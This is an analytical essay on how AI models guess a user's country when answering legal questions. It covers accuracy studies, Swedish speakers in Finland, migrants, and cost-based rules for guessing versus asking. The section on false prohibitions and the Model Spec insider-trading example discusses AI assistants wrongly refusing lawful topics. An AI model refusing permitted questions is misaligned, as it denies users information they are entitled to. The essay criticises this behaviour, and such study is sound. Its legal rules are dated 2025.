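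The early messages look less informative when the model is compared with a program that answers "India" for everyone, which would have been right 43.1% of the time. The model beat that by 15.5 percentage points using the first 5% of a user's history and by 38 points using all of it, so by this measure less than half the useful information came at the start. But the program has an unfair advantage because it uses the fact that nearly half the group was Indian, which the model wasn't given, so neither calculation is clearly the right one. The model was wrong for about 41% of users after the first 5% of their history and about 19% after all of it.

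The first 5% of a history can also be a lot of text. The donors sent in over 1.24 million messages, roughly a thousand per person on average, so 5% of an average history would be about 50 messages. For someone with only 20 messages, it would be one. The 58.6% figure combines such cases, and accuracy on a single message could be much lower.

The other version of the paper used a more generous score, which counted a user as correct if any of up to 20 guesses named the right country. Recall for Brazil was perfect under that score, compared with 0.81 for a single guess from the full history. An assistant has no survey answers to check its guesses against, so the single guess is the relevant measure. Recall for India was 0.90 under the generous score and 0.95 under the stricter one. A stricter score can't raise recall by itself, so the versions must also differ in some other way, and a difference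 of a few points between countries may not mean much.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 are much less capable than the models people use in late 2026. Larger models did better within each study. To choose a model, Zaman and Garimella tested four on samples of 100 country predictions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 72% of the time, two mid-sized models 75% and 79%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 86%. They did not test GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, and they note that a commercial model might infer more or refuse to guess.

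More recent models have been tested on artificial conversations. They did well with CAPRI's planted cues but poorly on the Canadian conversations of Oh and colleagues, which left out place names and currencies. Better models probably recognise more obscure cues, such as the name of an exam, a bus ticket or a brand of crisps. They may also rely less on the assumption that a good programmer must be American. Neither improvement would help with a message like "Is it legal to own a crossbow?", which contains almost no cues about the user's location.

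### From a user's history to one legal question

An assistant answering a short question in a new chat has much less text to work with than the models in these studies. It has perhaps ten words, while GPT-4 had an average of 11 Reddit comments and Llama had months of conversation. Assistants that remember earlier chats are in a position closer to that in Zaman and Garimella's study, but only with users who have built up a history.

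Legal questions, however, might contain more location cues than ordinary chat. People who have a problem with the authorities tend to mention which authorities, along with the fine or form they received. Even a short message like "My GP won't refer me for an abortion" points strongly to Britain or Ireland. Accuracy on Reddit comments or coding questions doesn't show how often legal questions contain such cues.

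The studies also asked for country of residence, which may be too coarse for a legal question or the wrong place. Each further level of detail adds errors. As an invented example, suppose an assistant recognises 90% of its American users as American and names the right state for 75% of those. It would then have the right state of residence for about 68% of its American users, and some of them would be asking about a different state.

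In both studies, the researchers told the model to guess. An assistant answering a legal question has no such instruction, and CAPRI showed that models often name a user's country correctly but then fail to use it. An assistant's answers may therefore fit users' locations less often than its guesses do. The model that read the ChatGPT histories also had to name a country even when it had little evidence. If it could have answered "unknown", it might have done so for some of the Nigerians it mistook for Americans, which would be less harmful than assigning them the wrong country.

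Confusing two places does no harm when they have the same law on the user's question, as Glasgow and Vancouver do on pepper spray. The same level of accuracy could therefore be acceptable for one question and dangerous for another.

To test this directly, researchers would take the first message from real legal conversations and ask each user which place's law they needed. They would then give an assistant the unedited message, without asking it to guess the location, and check whether its answer was right for that place. They would need enough users from each jurisdiction to report results separately, because an overall average can hide the difference if accuracy is high for users in Delhi but no better than chance for users in Karachi.

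## How often would expatriates and minority-language speakers be placed in the wrong country?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Researchers would need to ask migrants, international students or minority-language speakers which country's law they need, then check an assistant's answers to their own messages. Zaman and Garimella had real messages and knew where the writers lived, but they reported accuracy by country of residence, not origin, so a Ghanaian in Lagos counts the same as a Nigerian. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied the country of origin, using American, Iranian and Chinese biographies modelled on those of real PhD students. But it tested whether a stated origin makes a model's answers worse, not whether the model can tell where someone is.

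Average accuracy doesn't show how often expatriates and minority-language speakers would be misplaced. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) points out that researchers usually find test users the same way they find training users. If that method misses some groups, the accuracy figure may be too high or too low for them. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) warns against using language as a proxy for location, because it misses residents who write in other languages and picks up speakers who live elsewhere. For example, a program that equates Polish with Poland would fail to count a Pole in Toronto as a resident of Canada and would wrongly place them in Poland.

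Wang and Suresh's audit allows a rough estimate for Chinese speakers. With no added system prompt, the models applied Chinese law to about half of the Chinese prompts. Of the answers that applied only one country's law, about 98% used China's. A Chinese speaker in Toronto who typed the same prompts would therefore get Chinese law about half the time, a comparison or general principles most of the rest, and Canadian law alone hardly ever. This estimate holds only for prompts with as few location cues as those in the audit, and a real question might mention Ontario or a Canadian form.

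### Swedish speakers in Sweden and Finland

Official statistics can show what a simple rule would do, even without data on any assistant. Swedish is a useful example because most of its native speakers live in two countries, Sweden and Finland, and Finland counts them. Finland has two national languages, Finnish and Swedish, and began registering people's mother tongue in 1880, according to Folktinget (2025), an assembly that represents the country's Swedish speakers. At the end of 2025, Finland had 284,611 Swedish speakers, or 5.0% of the population, according to Statistikcentralen's *Finland i siffror 2026* (2026), a handbook from Finland's statistics office.

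Sweden has no such count. According to Iwona Kowal, attempts to include mother tongue in the census failed on the argument that it would break data protection law. The number of native Swedish speakers therefore has to be estimated between limits. The upper limit is the whole population, which was 10,605,529 in December 2025 according to Statistics Sweden's *Population statistics* (2026). Subtracting the 2,210,638 residents born abroad, a figure from the same office's *Folkmängd, antal, totalt, samtliga åldrar efter födelseregion, år, region och kön* (2026), gives a lower limit. This limit is rough because some people born in Sweden have another first language and some born abroad grew up with Swedish. A 2024 European Commission survey falls between the two limits, with native speakers at 94% according to languageknowledge.eu's *Swedish in Sweden*, a secondary page.

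Suppose that an assistant answers every message in Swedish with the law of Sweden, and that everyone asks about the country they live in. If S is the number of speakers in Sweden and F the number in Finland, then

accuracy = S / (S + F)

| Who counts as a Swedish speaker in Sweden | S | F | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone born in Sweden | 8,394,891 | 284,611 | 96.7% |
| 94% of residents | about 9,969,000 | 284,611 | 97.2% |
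| Every resident | 10,605,529 | 284,611 | 97.4% |

The rule places every Swedish speaker in Sweden, so it is right for about 97% of speakers whichever estimate is used, but wrong for all those in Finland. Recall is 100% for Sweden and 0% for Finland. Weighted F1, the measure behind Zaman and Garimella's headline result, would still be about 0.95 or 0.96, because Sweden's near-perfect score makes up almost all of the average. Average recall with equal weight for each country is 50%, which makes the failure in Finland visible.

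For some legal questions, placing a Swedish speaker from Finland in Sweden would be a serious error. Sweden allows abortion on request until the end of week 18, while Finland's limit is 12 weeks. A woman in the Finnish town of Vaasa who asked in Swedish how long she had to decide could be given the Swedish limit and wait until it was too late. Sweden has no blasphemy law, but Finland's criminal code punishes public blasphemy with up to six months in prison.

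An assistant could do better than the rule if a cue outweighed the difference in speaker numbers. Sweden has 29 to 37 times as many Swedish speakers as Finland, so a cue makes Finland the better guess only if its likelihood ratio is higher than that. Currency is one possible cue, because Finland uses the euro and Sweden the krona. If 20% of legal questions from Finland's Swedish speakers mentioned euros and 0.5% of those from Sweden did (invented numbers), the ratio would be 40, and a mention of euros would make Finland 52% to 58% likely. A mention of FPA, the Swedish initials of Finland's social insurance agency, would be a far stronger cue, because few people in Sweden deal with it.

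Real assistants may not follow such a strict rule. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that a model's preference for a country is better explained by the logarithm of its number of speakers (41% of the variation) than by the number itself (14%). Small countries therefore get more attention than they would in proportion to their speakers. But Finland has far fewer Swedish speakers than LocQA's threshold of a million native speakers, so a model could give all of them wrong answers without lowering its score on a test built this way.

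The register is also an imperfect guide to who writes in Swedish. It lists one mother tongue per person, so it misses Finnish speakers who are equally comfortable in Swedish. *The other official language* (Belhaj and Alkan, 2025) describes immigrants who settled in Finland using Swedish instead of Finnish. The rule would place them in Sweden, although Swedish is an official language of Finland. Even a correct guess of Finland may not be enough for users on Åland, a self-governing and mainly Swedish-speaking group of islands with about 31,000 residents, because Åland has some laws of its own, such as its hunting law.

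### Spanish in the United States and Russian in Finland

No country has a majority of the world's Spanish speakers, so any rule that maps Spanish to one country is wrong for most of them. A rule that chose Mexico would apply Mexican law to all of the tens of millions of Spanish speakers in the United States. Migration figures give only a partial idea of their number. The United Nations' *International Migrant Stock 2024* (UN DESA, 2025) estimates that 27 million people from Latin America and the Caribbean live in Northern America. That figure includes people in Canada, as well as Brazilians, Haitians and Jamaicans, whose first language is usually not Spanish. It excludes everyone born in the United States, including those who grew up speaking Spanish at home.

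These users may benefit from a fault in models that bring up American law when asked a question in Spanish. If the question is about abortion, the answer misleads a woman in Honduras but gives a woman in Houston the law of the right country. The woman in Houston still needs the law of her state, because Texas bans nearly all abortions and neighbouring New Mexico allows them.

Models can mistakenly choose the smaller of two countries that share a language. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) tested how well models guess nationality from a person's name. A language model labelled a Cameroonian called Francis Zé as French, and the errors in the test also included Brazilians labelled Portuguese, although Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal. Names indicate ancestry more than residence, so this is only indirect evidence about messages, but it suggests that sharing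 a language with a former colonial power can be enough to cause confusion.

Russian speakers in Finland are a more extreme case than Swedish speakers. Statistikcentralen counted 102,618 of them at the end of 2025. UN DESA's figures imply that Russia has roughly 143 million people, about 1,400 times as many. If we consider only these two countries and treat everyone in Russia as a Russian speaker, a rule that maps Russian to Russia would be right 99.93% of the time. The rule looks more accurate when the minority is smaller. The same applies to Russian speakers in Estonia and Hungarian speakers in Romania, although they make up a larger share of the countries where they live.

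Knowing these users' nationality wouldn't make the rule work. Finland had 33,848 residents with Russian citizenship, about a third of the number of Russian speakers. The other Russian speakers include people from Estonia and elsewhere, and people with Finnish passports.

An assistant that places a user in the wrong country can still give a correct answer. Finland and Russia both allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks, so a Russian speaker in Helsinki who was given Russian law would read the correct limit. She might then follow the wrong procedure, because the two countries arrange appointments differently.

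### What migrant numbers can and can't show

The world had 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7% of its population, up from 154 million and 2.9% in 1990. These are UN DESA's current estimates, and the *World Migration Report 2026* from IOM, the UN's migration agency, uses the same total. In some countries most residents are migrants, including the United Arab Emirates (74.0%), Qatar (76.7%) and Kuwait (67.3%).

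Take a woman from Kerala who lives in Dubai and asks in Malayalam, an Indian language, whether she can end a pregnancy. India allows abortion on fairly broad grounds up to 20 weeks, while the Emirates allow it only in specific circumstances. An assistant that assumed she was in India could lead her into a criminal offence. But it would be wrong to conclude that assistants misplace 74% of people in the Emirates, or 3.7% of people worldwide. For mistakes caused by a migrant's language, the chain looks like this:

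share misplaced = m × h × n × f

Here m is the share of residents who are migrants, and h is the share of those migrants who write in a language that points to another country. n is the share of their messages in which nothing else corrects that impression, and f is the share of those messages that the assistant answers as if the user lived in the other country.

For the Emirates, m is 0.74. If h and f were 0.5 and n were 0.4, the assistant would misplace about 7% of residents. With the same values and the worldwide m of 0.037, it would misplace about 0.4% of people. These results would rise to 74% and 3.7% if h, n and f were all 1, and would be close to zero if any of the three were close to zero. Only m has an official figure. Wang and Suresh's audit provides limited evidence about f for Chinese, and h and n are unknown.

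Both h and n are probably well below 1. Many migrants write in the local language, sometimes because they have always spoken it. Colombia's migrant population grew from 126,000 in 2010 to about 3.1 million in 2024, mostly because Venezuelans moved there. A Venezuelan in Bogotá writes in Spanish like her neighbours, so her language isn't evidence that she is in Venezuela rather than Colombia. Other migrants mention a local office or street, or say where they are. People who moved recently may do this more often than people who have never had to think about where they are.

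The formula also leaves out some people who could be placed in the wrong country. An Indian engineer in Dubai who writes in English gives no cue that points to India, but an assistant could still answer him with American law. The formula also omits Swedish speakers whose families have lived in Finland for centuries, because they aren't migrants. The UN definition of a migrant usually requires a year of residence, which excludes tourists and some exchange students. The UN uses country of birth where such data exist and citizenship elsewhere, so someone born in Dubai to Indian parents may or may not be counted.

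Assistant users aren't a random sample of residents. In Finland, 41% of people aged 16 to 89 had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey, but only 12% of those aged 65 to 74 had, according to Statistics Finland. If the country's Swedish speakers had the same ages and habits as everyone else, roughly 100,000 of them would be users. Who asks also depends on the topic. Only about a third of migrants in the Emirates are women, so migrants' share of abortion questions may be quite different from their share of the population.

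### American spelling and a price in pounds

The hardest messages to place contain cues from two countries. Suppose an American who has moved to Leeds writes, "My neighbor says I need a license for my grandfather's shotgun. I've already paid £150 for a steel cabinet. Is he right?"

The spellings "neighbor" and "license" suggest the United States, while the price she paid for the cabinet suggests the United Kingdom. The price should count for more in inferring her legal location, because her spelling reflects where she learned to spell, while people normally buy cabinets where they intend to use them.

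The calculation can use the invented prior from the pepper-spray example, in which 45 users need American law for every 8 who need British law. Suppose that American spelling is 10 times as common in messages from the United States as in those from Britain. The two words count as one cue, because they reflect one habit. Suppose also that a purchase in pounds is 500 times as common in messages from Britain. The odds are then

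(45 × 10) : (8 × 500) = 450 : 4,000

Britain is therefore about 90% likely. The neighbour is right, since keeping a shotgun there without a certificate is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. In many American states, she could keep it without a licence. If the assistant went by her spelling, it could tell her to ignore the neighbour's correct advice.

Currency is a less reliable cue to location when people send money abroad. Migrants were expected to send about $905 billion in remittances in 2024 (IOM), of which $685 billion would go to low- and middle-income countries (ReliefWeb summary). Many migrants therefore deal regularly in foreign currencies. A Filipino nurse in Leeds might write: "I sent 20,000 pesos home and I'm broke until Friday. Can I get fined for carrying pepper spray on my way to work?" The Philippines allows pepper spray for self-defence, so an assistant that relied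 on the currency would tell her she could carry something Britain treats as a firearm. The word "home" could also mislead it, because many migrants use it for the country they left.

When a user owns property in another country, even a good cue of where he lives can suggest the wrong law. A Pole in Toronto may own a flat in Kraków and ask, in Polish, whether the police can hold him responsible for cannabis plants that his tenant is growing there. If he mentioned his Ontario health card earlier in the conversation, that is excellent evidence that he lives in Canada, but he needs Polish law because the flat is in Poland.

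A tax question may involve more than one country. An American who earns £60,000 in London normally has to file a US return as well as deal with British tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Her American spelling and her salary in pounds are both good cues, and an assistant should not discard one because of the other.

In all these cases, the most important cue is the one connected to the act the user is asking about. The cabinet is relevant because it is for the shotgun, but the pesos are unrelated to the pepper spray. A currency should outweigh spelling when it is used for a local purchase, a wage or a fine that is part of the problem. It should count for much less when it relates to a gift, an online price or a relative's debt. It is unknown how reliably today's assistants make this distinction.

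### Who would notice the wrong country's law?

An answer for the wrong country does less harm if the user spots the mistake. Wang and Suresh argue that users usually have to detect it themselves, and that multilingual users who know less about local institutions are especially vulnerable. These users may look for the wrong agency, follow a procedure that doesn't apply to them, or miss a benefit they could have claimed. This is an inference from how the models behaved, since the audit had no real users.

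People can often tell that an answer is meant for another country from the institution it names, but only if they know the local one. A lifelong resident of Leeds who is told to contact the IRS will probably realise that the answer is American, but someone who arrived from Hanoi last month may not know what the British tax office is called. Newcomers can follow the rules of the country they left without suspecting that the local rules differ, as did the students whom the law firm BSQ represented over pepper spray.

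Some answers about the wrong country contain no such warning for any reader. In Swedish, the parliaments of Sweden and Finland are both called *riksdagen*, and their supreme courts are both called *Högsta domstolen*. An answer that mentions these institutions could be about either country, and an answer like "Yes, until week 18" mentions no institution.

It is less certain that migrants notice fewer mistakes than other people. They know from experience that rules differ between countries, which may make them more suspicious of an answer. Swedish speakers in Finland have read books and websites from Sweden all their lives and are probably used to checking which country a text is about. Someone who has lived in only one country may never think to check. Researchers could test this by showing the same wrong-country answer to newcomers and lifelong residents and counting how many in each group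 object.

Recent arrivals who can't read the local language are most likely to have trouble, because they would struggle to check an answer against a government website. The number of Ukrainian speakers in Finland rose from 8,761 at the end of 2022 to 46,696 at the end of 2025, according to Statistics Finland. Most of them are new to Finnish institutions, and a question in Ukrainian suggests Ukraine, whose law no longer governs most of what they do. Nobody has counted how many of them have received answers based on Ukrainian law from an assistant, or how many believed those answers.

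## When should an assistant answer on a guess, and when should it ask?

An assistant that can't tell whether a Swedish speaker lives in Sweden or Finland can ask her, but answering takes time, and she may give up. Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Four questions with two answers each

The table gives one question each on drugs, firearms, abortion and blasphemy, with the law in two places that an assistant could confuse based on the same cues. The rules are as of 2025 and may have changed, so anyone who needs one should check the current statute.

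| Question | Cues that fit both places | Law in one place | Law in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I carry a bit of weed on me?" | "Colour", dollars, "Hamilton" | Canada's Cannabis Act lets adults carry up to 30 grams of dried cannabis in public. | New Zealand's Misuse of Drugs Act makes possession a crime, with up to three months in prison. |
| "Can I buy a handgun to keep at home?" | Dollars, 911, height in feet | US federal law lets licensed dealers sell handguns to most people aged 21 or over after a background check. Some states require more. | Canada's Firearms Act bars nearly all individuals from buying one. |
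| "How long do I have to decide about an abortion?" | Swedish | Sweden's Abortion Act allows it on request until the end of week 18. | Finland's abortion law allows it on request until the end of week 12. A later one generally needs a permit. |
| "Can I get in trouble for a joke about the Prophet?" | English, rupees, lakhs | Section 295-C of Pakistan's penal code makes insulting the Prophet Muhammad punishable by death. | Section 299 of India's penal code sets up to three years in prison for deliberate and malicious insults to religion. |

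A wrong guess about the user's location reverses the answer for cannabis and handguns, and changes a deadline for abortion. The answer to the blasphemy question is something like "yes, you could" in both countries, but the penalties differ widely.

### False permission and false prohibition

An assistant gives a *false permission* when it tells a user that a crime is lawful, and a *false prohibition* when it tells a user that a lawful act is forbidden or refuses to help with it. For example, applying Canadian cannabis law to a user in New Zealand gives a false permission, and the reverse mistake gives a false prohibition.

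False permission is often the worse mistake with drugs and guns, because it can lead to an arrest, while a false prohibition may only mean an evening without cannabis. With abortion, the worse mistake depends on the week of pregnancy. If a woman in Sweden is in week 14 and asks whether she has left it too late, an assistant that gives her Finland's limit may lead her to continue a pregnancy she didn't want, although she had another month to decide. For a woman in Finland who is in week 10, the danger is being given Sweden's limit, as in the Vaasa example.

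False prohibitions are also harder to detect than false permissions. A person who acts on a false permission may learn of the mistake from the police, while someone who gives up a lawful choice may never find out. False permissions therefore probably make up a larger share of news reports and complaints than of actual errors.

An assistant can also wrongly tell a user that something is prohibited by treating a topic as illegal everywhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who types only "legal insider trading". Under these guidelines, the model should explain that company insiders may trade their own firm's shares if they follow the rules of the country's regulator. The model violates the guidelines if it calls insider trading illegal and refuses to discuss it.

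### The decision rule

Answering on a guess makes sense only if

p × L < c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong for this user, L is the harm from a wrong answer, and c is the burden of asking, which includes the user's time, the chance that she leaves without an answer, and any privacy she gives up by replying. Nobody has measured L or c for legal questions, so the numbers below are invented. They set c to 1 and express other harms as multiples of it.

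The earlier calculation for a cannabis message from "Hamilton" gave a 64% chance that the user was in Canada, a 32% chance of New Zealand, and a few per cent for other countries. An assistant that answered "yes" under Canadian law could be wrong 36% of the time. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the expected harm of guessing is 0.36 × 50 = 18 times that of asking, so the assistant should ask. If the user had also mentioned an Ontario health card, the chance of error might be 0.5%. The expected harm of guessing would then be only 0.25 times that of asking, and a question would waste the user's time.

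Low stakes can justify a much less certain guess. If a user is idly curious about how many days of paid holiday people get, a wrong answer might be only twice as bad as asking a question. Even with a 30% chance of error, guessing would then be, on average, 0.6 times as bad as asking, so the assistant should answer.

The rule assumes that asking always leads to the right place. In practice a user may misread the question, or name the city she lives in when she is asking about her sister's. If r is the chance of error that remains after she replies, asking is worthwhile only when

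(p − r) × L > c

A poorly worded question raises r. Even truthful answers to "Where are you?" would have misled an assistant about the brother in Sydney and the woman planning a trip to London. An assistant can ask for the legal location directly with "Which country or state is this about?"

### When the two errors have different costs

With a yes-or-no question, the assistant can make either error, and they rarely cost the same. Let q be the chance that the act is lawful in the place the user needs. Let F be the cost of a false permission and H the cost of a false prohibition. Then

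expected cost of "yes" = (1 − q) × F

expected cost of "no" = q × H

Suppose that for carrying cannabis F is 50 and H is 5.

| Chance that it is lawful | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 0.5 | 1 | "No" |
| 64% | 18 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.75 | 1 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.95 | 1 | "Yes" |

With these losses, the assistant should say "no" if the chance that carrying cannabis is lawful is below 20%, say "yes" if it is above 98%, and ask in between. It should still ask, for example, when there is a 95% chance that the user is in a country where carrying it is lawful.

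Giving the stricter of two laws whenever the user's location is uncertain works tolerably for cannabis, where the loss from answering "no" is at most 5, but badly for the woman in week 14 who asks in Swedish whether she is too late for an abortion. About 97% of Swedish speakers live in Sweden, so the stricter Finnish limit would be wrong for nearly all the women who ask. If wrongly giving up on an abortion is a loss of 500, the expected loss from giving the Finnish limit is 0.97 × 500 = 485.

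Answering with Swedish law is far better, but it still misleads the 3% who are in Finland. They would believe they had weeks to spare when they should be applying for a permit. If that error carries a loss of 50, the expected loss is 1.5, slightly more than the loss from asking. At 97% certainty, asking is better whenever the loss from an error would be more than about 33 times the loss from asking. For most people, an error about an abortion deadline would surely exceed that threshold.

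### When asking gains nothing

If the law is the same everywhere the user might plausibly be, as it is for pepper spray in Glasgow and Vancouver, guessing the wrong place won't make the answer wrong, so the assistant should answer without asking.

Before deciding whether to ask for a user's location, an assistant should list the likely jurisdictions and work out the answer for each. It should ask only if the answers differ in a way that matters. An assistant that asked whenever a message mentioned a law would ask many pointless questions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants "is weed legal here?" translated into German. The assistant doesn't need to know where the user is, because the translation is the same for Germany, Austria and Switzerland even though their cannabis laws differ.

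Whether the answer varies by location can also depend on how much the user wants to know. "Can I carry pepper spray?" has the same answer in Glasgow and Vancouver, but "What will happen to me if the police find it?" does not, because the penalties and procedures differ. Users who ask the first question often want the second answered too, so an assistant that doesn't ask where the user is should not include one country's maximum sentence in its answer.

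### When the country is certain but the state isn't

Suppose a user mentions her Medicaid card and a price in dollars, says she is American, and asks whether she can get an abortion. These cues establish her country, but the answer depends on her state, because Texas bans nearly all abortions and neighbouring New Mexico allows them. If there is a 30% chance that she lives in a state with a near-total ban, and the harm of a wrong answer is scored at 100, a plain "yes" has an expected harm of 30. Asking for her state would reduce that to nearly zero, while asking for her country would try her patience without reducing it.

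A user's home state doesn't fully determine her options for getting an abortion. A woman in Houston may be able to travel to New Mexico, where clinics operate under New Mexico law. An assistant that told her only that Texas bans abortion would be right about Texas law but could leave her thinking she had no lawful option.

If a user is clearly in Canada, an assistant can answer the handgun question without asking for the province, because the freeze on handgun sales is federal. For a user in the United States, the state may add a permit requirement or a waiting period, so a short answer about federal law should mention that state rules also apply.

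### Five ways to respond

An assistant has other options besides asking and guessing. The table compares five replies to "Can I carry a bit of weed on me?" from a user in "Hamilton", using the same invented probabilities and a penalty of 50 for a wrong answer.

| Response | Example | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | "Yes, up to 30 grams." | 18 |
| Guess with the assumption first | "If you're in Canada, yes, up to 30 grams." | 3.6 |
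| Short answer for several places | "In Canada, yes, up to 30 grams. In New Zealand, no." | 0.6 |
| Clarifying question | "Is that Hamilton in Ontario or in New Zealand?" | 1 |
| General answer | "It depends on the country. Some allow small amounts." | 5 |

If the assistant assumes Canadian law without saying so, its reply is the quickest to read. This is ideal for the 64% of users who need Canadian law, but the other 36% get no sign that the answer relies on the wrong country's law.

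Stating the assumption doesn't make the guess more accurate, but it lets some users see that the answer isn't for them. If d is the share of misplaced users who notice, the expected cost falls to

p × (1 − d) × L

The figure of 3.6 assumes that 80% of users notice a wrong guess when the assistant states it. Stating the guess takes about six words and, at that rate, raises the chance of error at which asking becomes the better choice from 2% to 10%. But the 80% is itself a guess, and it may be too high for users who read quickly or don't know that the rules differ between countries.

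Where the assistant states its assumption probably matters too. A worried user may stop reading after "Yes, up to 30 grams" and miss a note about Canada at the end of the reply.

A short answer for several places does best in this example because only two countries are likely, and their rules fit into two sentences. This answer covers 96% of users. If 80% of the rest notice that neither country is theirs, the expected loss from errors is 0.04 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.4, and the table includes another 0.2 for the extra reading. The advantage shrinks when each country's rule takes a paragraph to explain, and it disappears when the candidates are 15 Spanish-speaking countries or 50 American states.

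Asking a clarifying question is most reliable when the user could be in many places and the stakes are high. An assistant can also combine the question with another response, for example by giving the rules for Canada and New Zealand and then asking which Hamilton the user meant. The user may then have the answer without replying.

A general answer can't apply the wrong country's law, but it may leave the user no better informed, as many did in Ryan and Hardie's test. The 5 in the table stands for the trouble of looking elsewhere, and it would be higher for someone with nowhere else to look. General answers are most useful when the user wants to understand a subject, such as how bail works. They are usually not good enough for questions like "Can I carry this?"

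### Wang and Suresh's advice

Wang and Suresh recommend that, when the answer depends strongly on national or regional rules and the user has not named a place, the assistant should say that the rules vary and ask for the location. If it has to answer before it knows the location, they prefer a brief outline covering several jurisdictions to assuming one without telling the user. If the assistant still answers for a single country, it should say so at the start. Once the user has named a jurisdiction, the assistant should keep strictly to it.

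They also warn against overdoing either remedy. Frequent questions make the assistant harder to use, and may especially burden newcomers, international students and multilingual users who don't yet know the local terms. Long answers about many countries are hard to read. The users most at risk when an assistant silently assumes a location could therefore also struggle most with the alternatives.

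This advice is harder to apply than it looks, because a question can depend strongly on national rules and still not justify a clarifying question, as with pepper spray in Glasgow and Vancouver. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and Suresh limit their recommendation to cases where the assistant cannot infer the jurisdiction reliably, which is closer to the decision rule. It would be closer still if it also considered how harmful an error would be, since 95% certainty is enough for a question about holidays but perhaps not for one about guns.

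The audit didn't test the advice. Wang and Suresh had no separate label for clarifying questions, so their results don't show how often the models asked them. They call for user studies on whether questions, scope labels and short comparisons help people notice a mismatch.

### Research on clarifying questions

People often leave out context when they question language models. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare models. GPT-4o classified about 18% as missing essential information ("What is the best team in the league?") and about 2% as ambiguous ("What is a transformer?"). In a separate test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all classified 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context.

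The models then wrote follow-up questions with lists of possible answers. The questions could cover context such as the user's geographical location, age, expertise, profession and preferred length of answer. Malaviya and colleagues had 251 people check the results for a sample of 154 queries. The majority judged about 76% of the questions important, and found the lists realistic about 90% of the time and complete about 75% of the time.

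So models from 2024 could already write sensible clarifying questions. The harder problem is choosing among them. Even after filtering, queries had an average of 9.32 follow-up questions each, far more than a user asking whether she may carry pepper spray would answer. The decision rule can help here too. An assistant should ask about the user's location before her age if location is more likely to change the answer, or if the change would matter more.

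Malaviya and colleagues tested whether adding context changes how people and models judge an answer, and found that it does. Their study can't show how much effort follow-up questions demand of users or how often they make users leave in frustration, because GPT-4o, not real users, chose the answers to those questions.

Without context, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and the rest were ties. When both the models and the judges had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. A judge who doesn't know where a user lives can't mark down an answer about pepper spray for applying the wrong country's law. If developers train assistants on judgments made without context, they may reward fluent answers that rest on an unstated guess over clarifying questions, though the study didn't test this.

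### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI gives its models a version of the decision rule in words. They should "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", and check the context or trusted outside sources for the missing information before asking. They should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless the request is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

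Three of its examples show when the company wants the model to guess and when it wants the model to ask. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. The company counts it as a violation to ask which Rochester the user means. If a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team or cover them all, unless it remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing ibuprofen. A question about carrying a handgun seems closer to the pill bottle example than to the Rochester one, because the user may not notice a wrong guess about their location until it has done harm.

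OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A silent guess about a user's country can therefore lead to either the best outcome or the worst. The ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so it isn't enough to decide whether a 5% risk of a wrong answer is acceptable.

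Sometimes an assistant should answer on a guess even when the user's location matters a great deal. For a user who may be suicidal, asking about location would delay help. One of the example replies therefore gives the American crisis line, 988, tells people outside the United States to check with their local health services, and leaves the user to correct the guess if it is wrong.

The guidelines also call for a short disclaimer on legal topics, such as a suggestion to see a professional. The assistant should still say which jurisdiction its answer covers, because a reader in Leeds can't tell from "I'm not a lawyer" that the rule she has just read applies in California.

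These examples come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a December addition for users aged 13 to 17. Published guidelines are also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

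### Do people with legal problems say where they are?

Assistants would seldom need to guess or ask if most users named their location. The closest evidence on whether they do is JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, which reports a survey that the British legal charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the 3,287 people surveyed, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 shared their conversations.

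JUSTICE doesn't report how many of the 77 stated where they were, but its examples include some strong cues. One person asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff about council tax, which suggests England or Wales. Another complained about a conveyancing solicitor, and a third pasted in an email from a lawyer. Real legal conversations may therefore reveal more about location than a bare test question. Questions about other common subjects, such as faulty goods and refunds, could come from almost anywhere.

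The sample can't settle this question, partly because users chose which conversations to share and about two-thirds shared none. The disputes JUSTICE lists are also mostly about shopping, housing, work and family, and people may be more guarded about where they live when they ask about drugs or abortion.

In the survey, chatbot users used an average of 3.7 sources of help, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone, so another source might catch an answer based on the wrong country's law. But some users told the chatbot they felt frightened or "lost and powerless", and several wanted answers in simple terms. For them, "Where did this happen?" is a better question than "Which jurisdiction applies?"

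### When the stated location is false

Users can give a false location by mistake, to protect their privacy, or to get an answer they expect the assistant to withhold. If the question is about what the law is, the assistant seldom needs to check the location, because an answer that names the place, such as "In Canada, adults can carry up to 30 grams", is true wherever the user is. Naming the place also gives users who made a mistake a chance to notice it.

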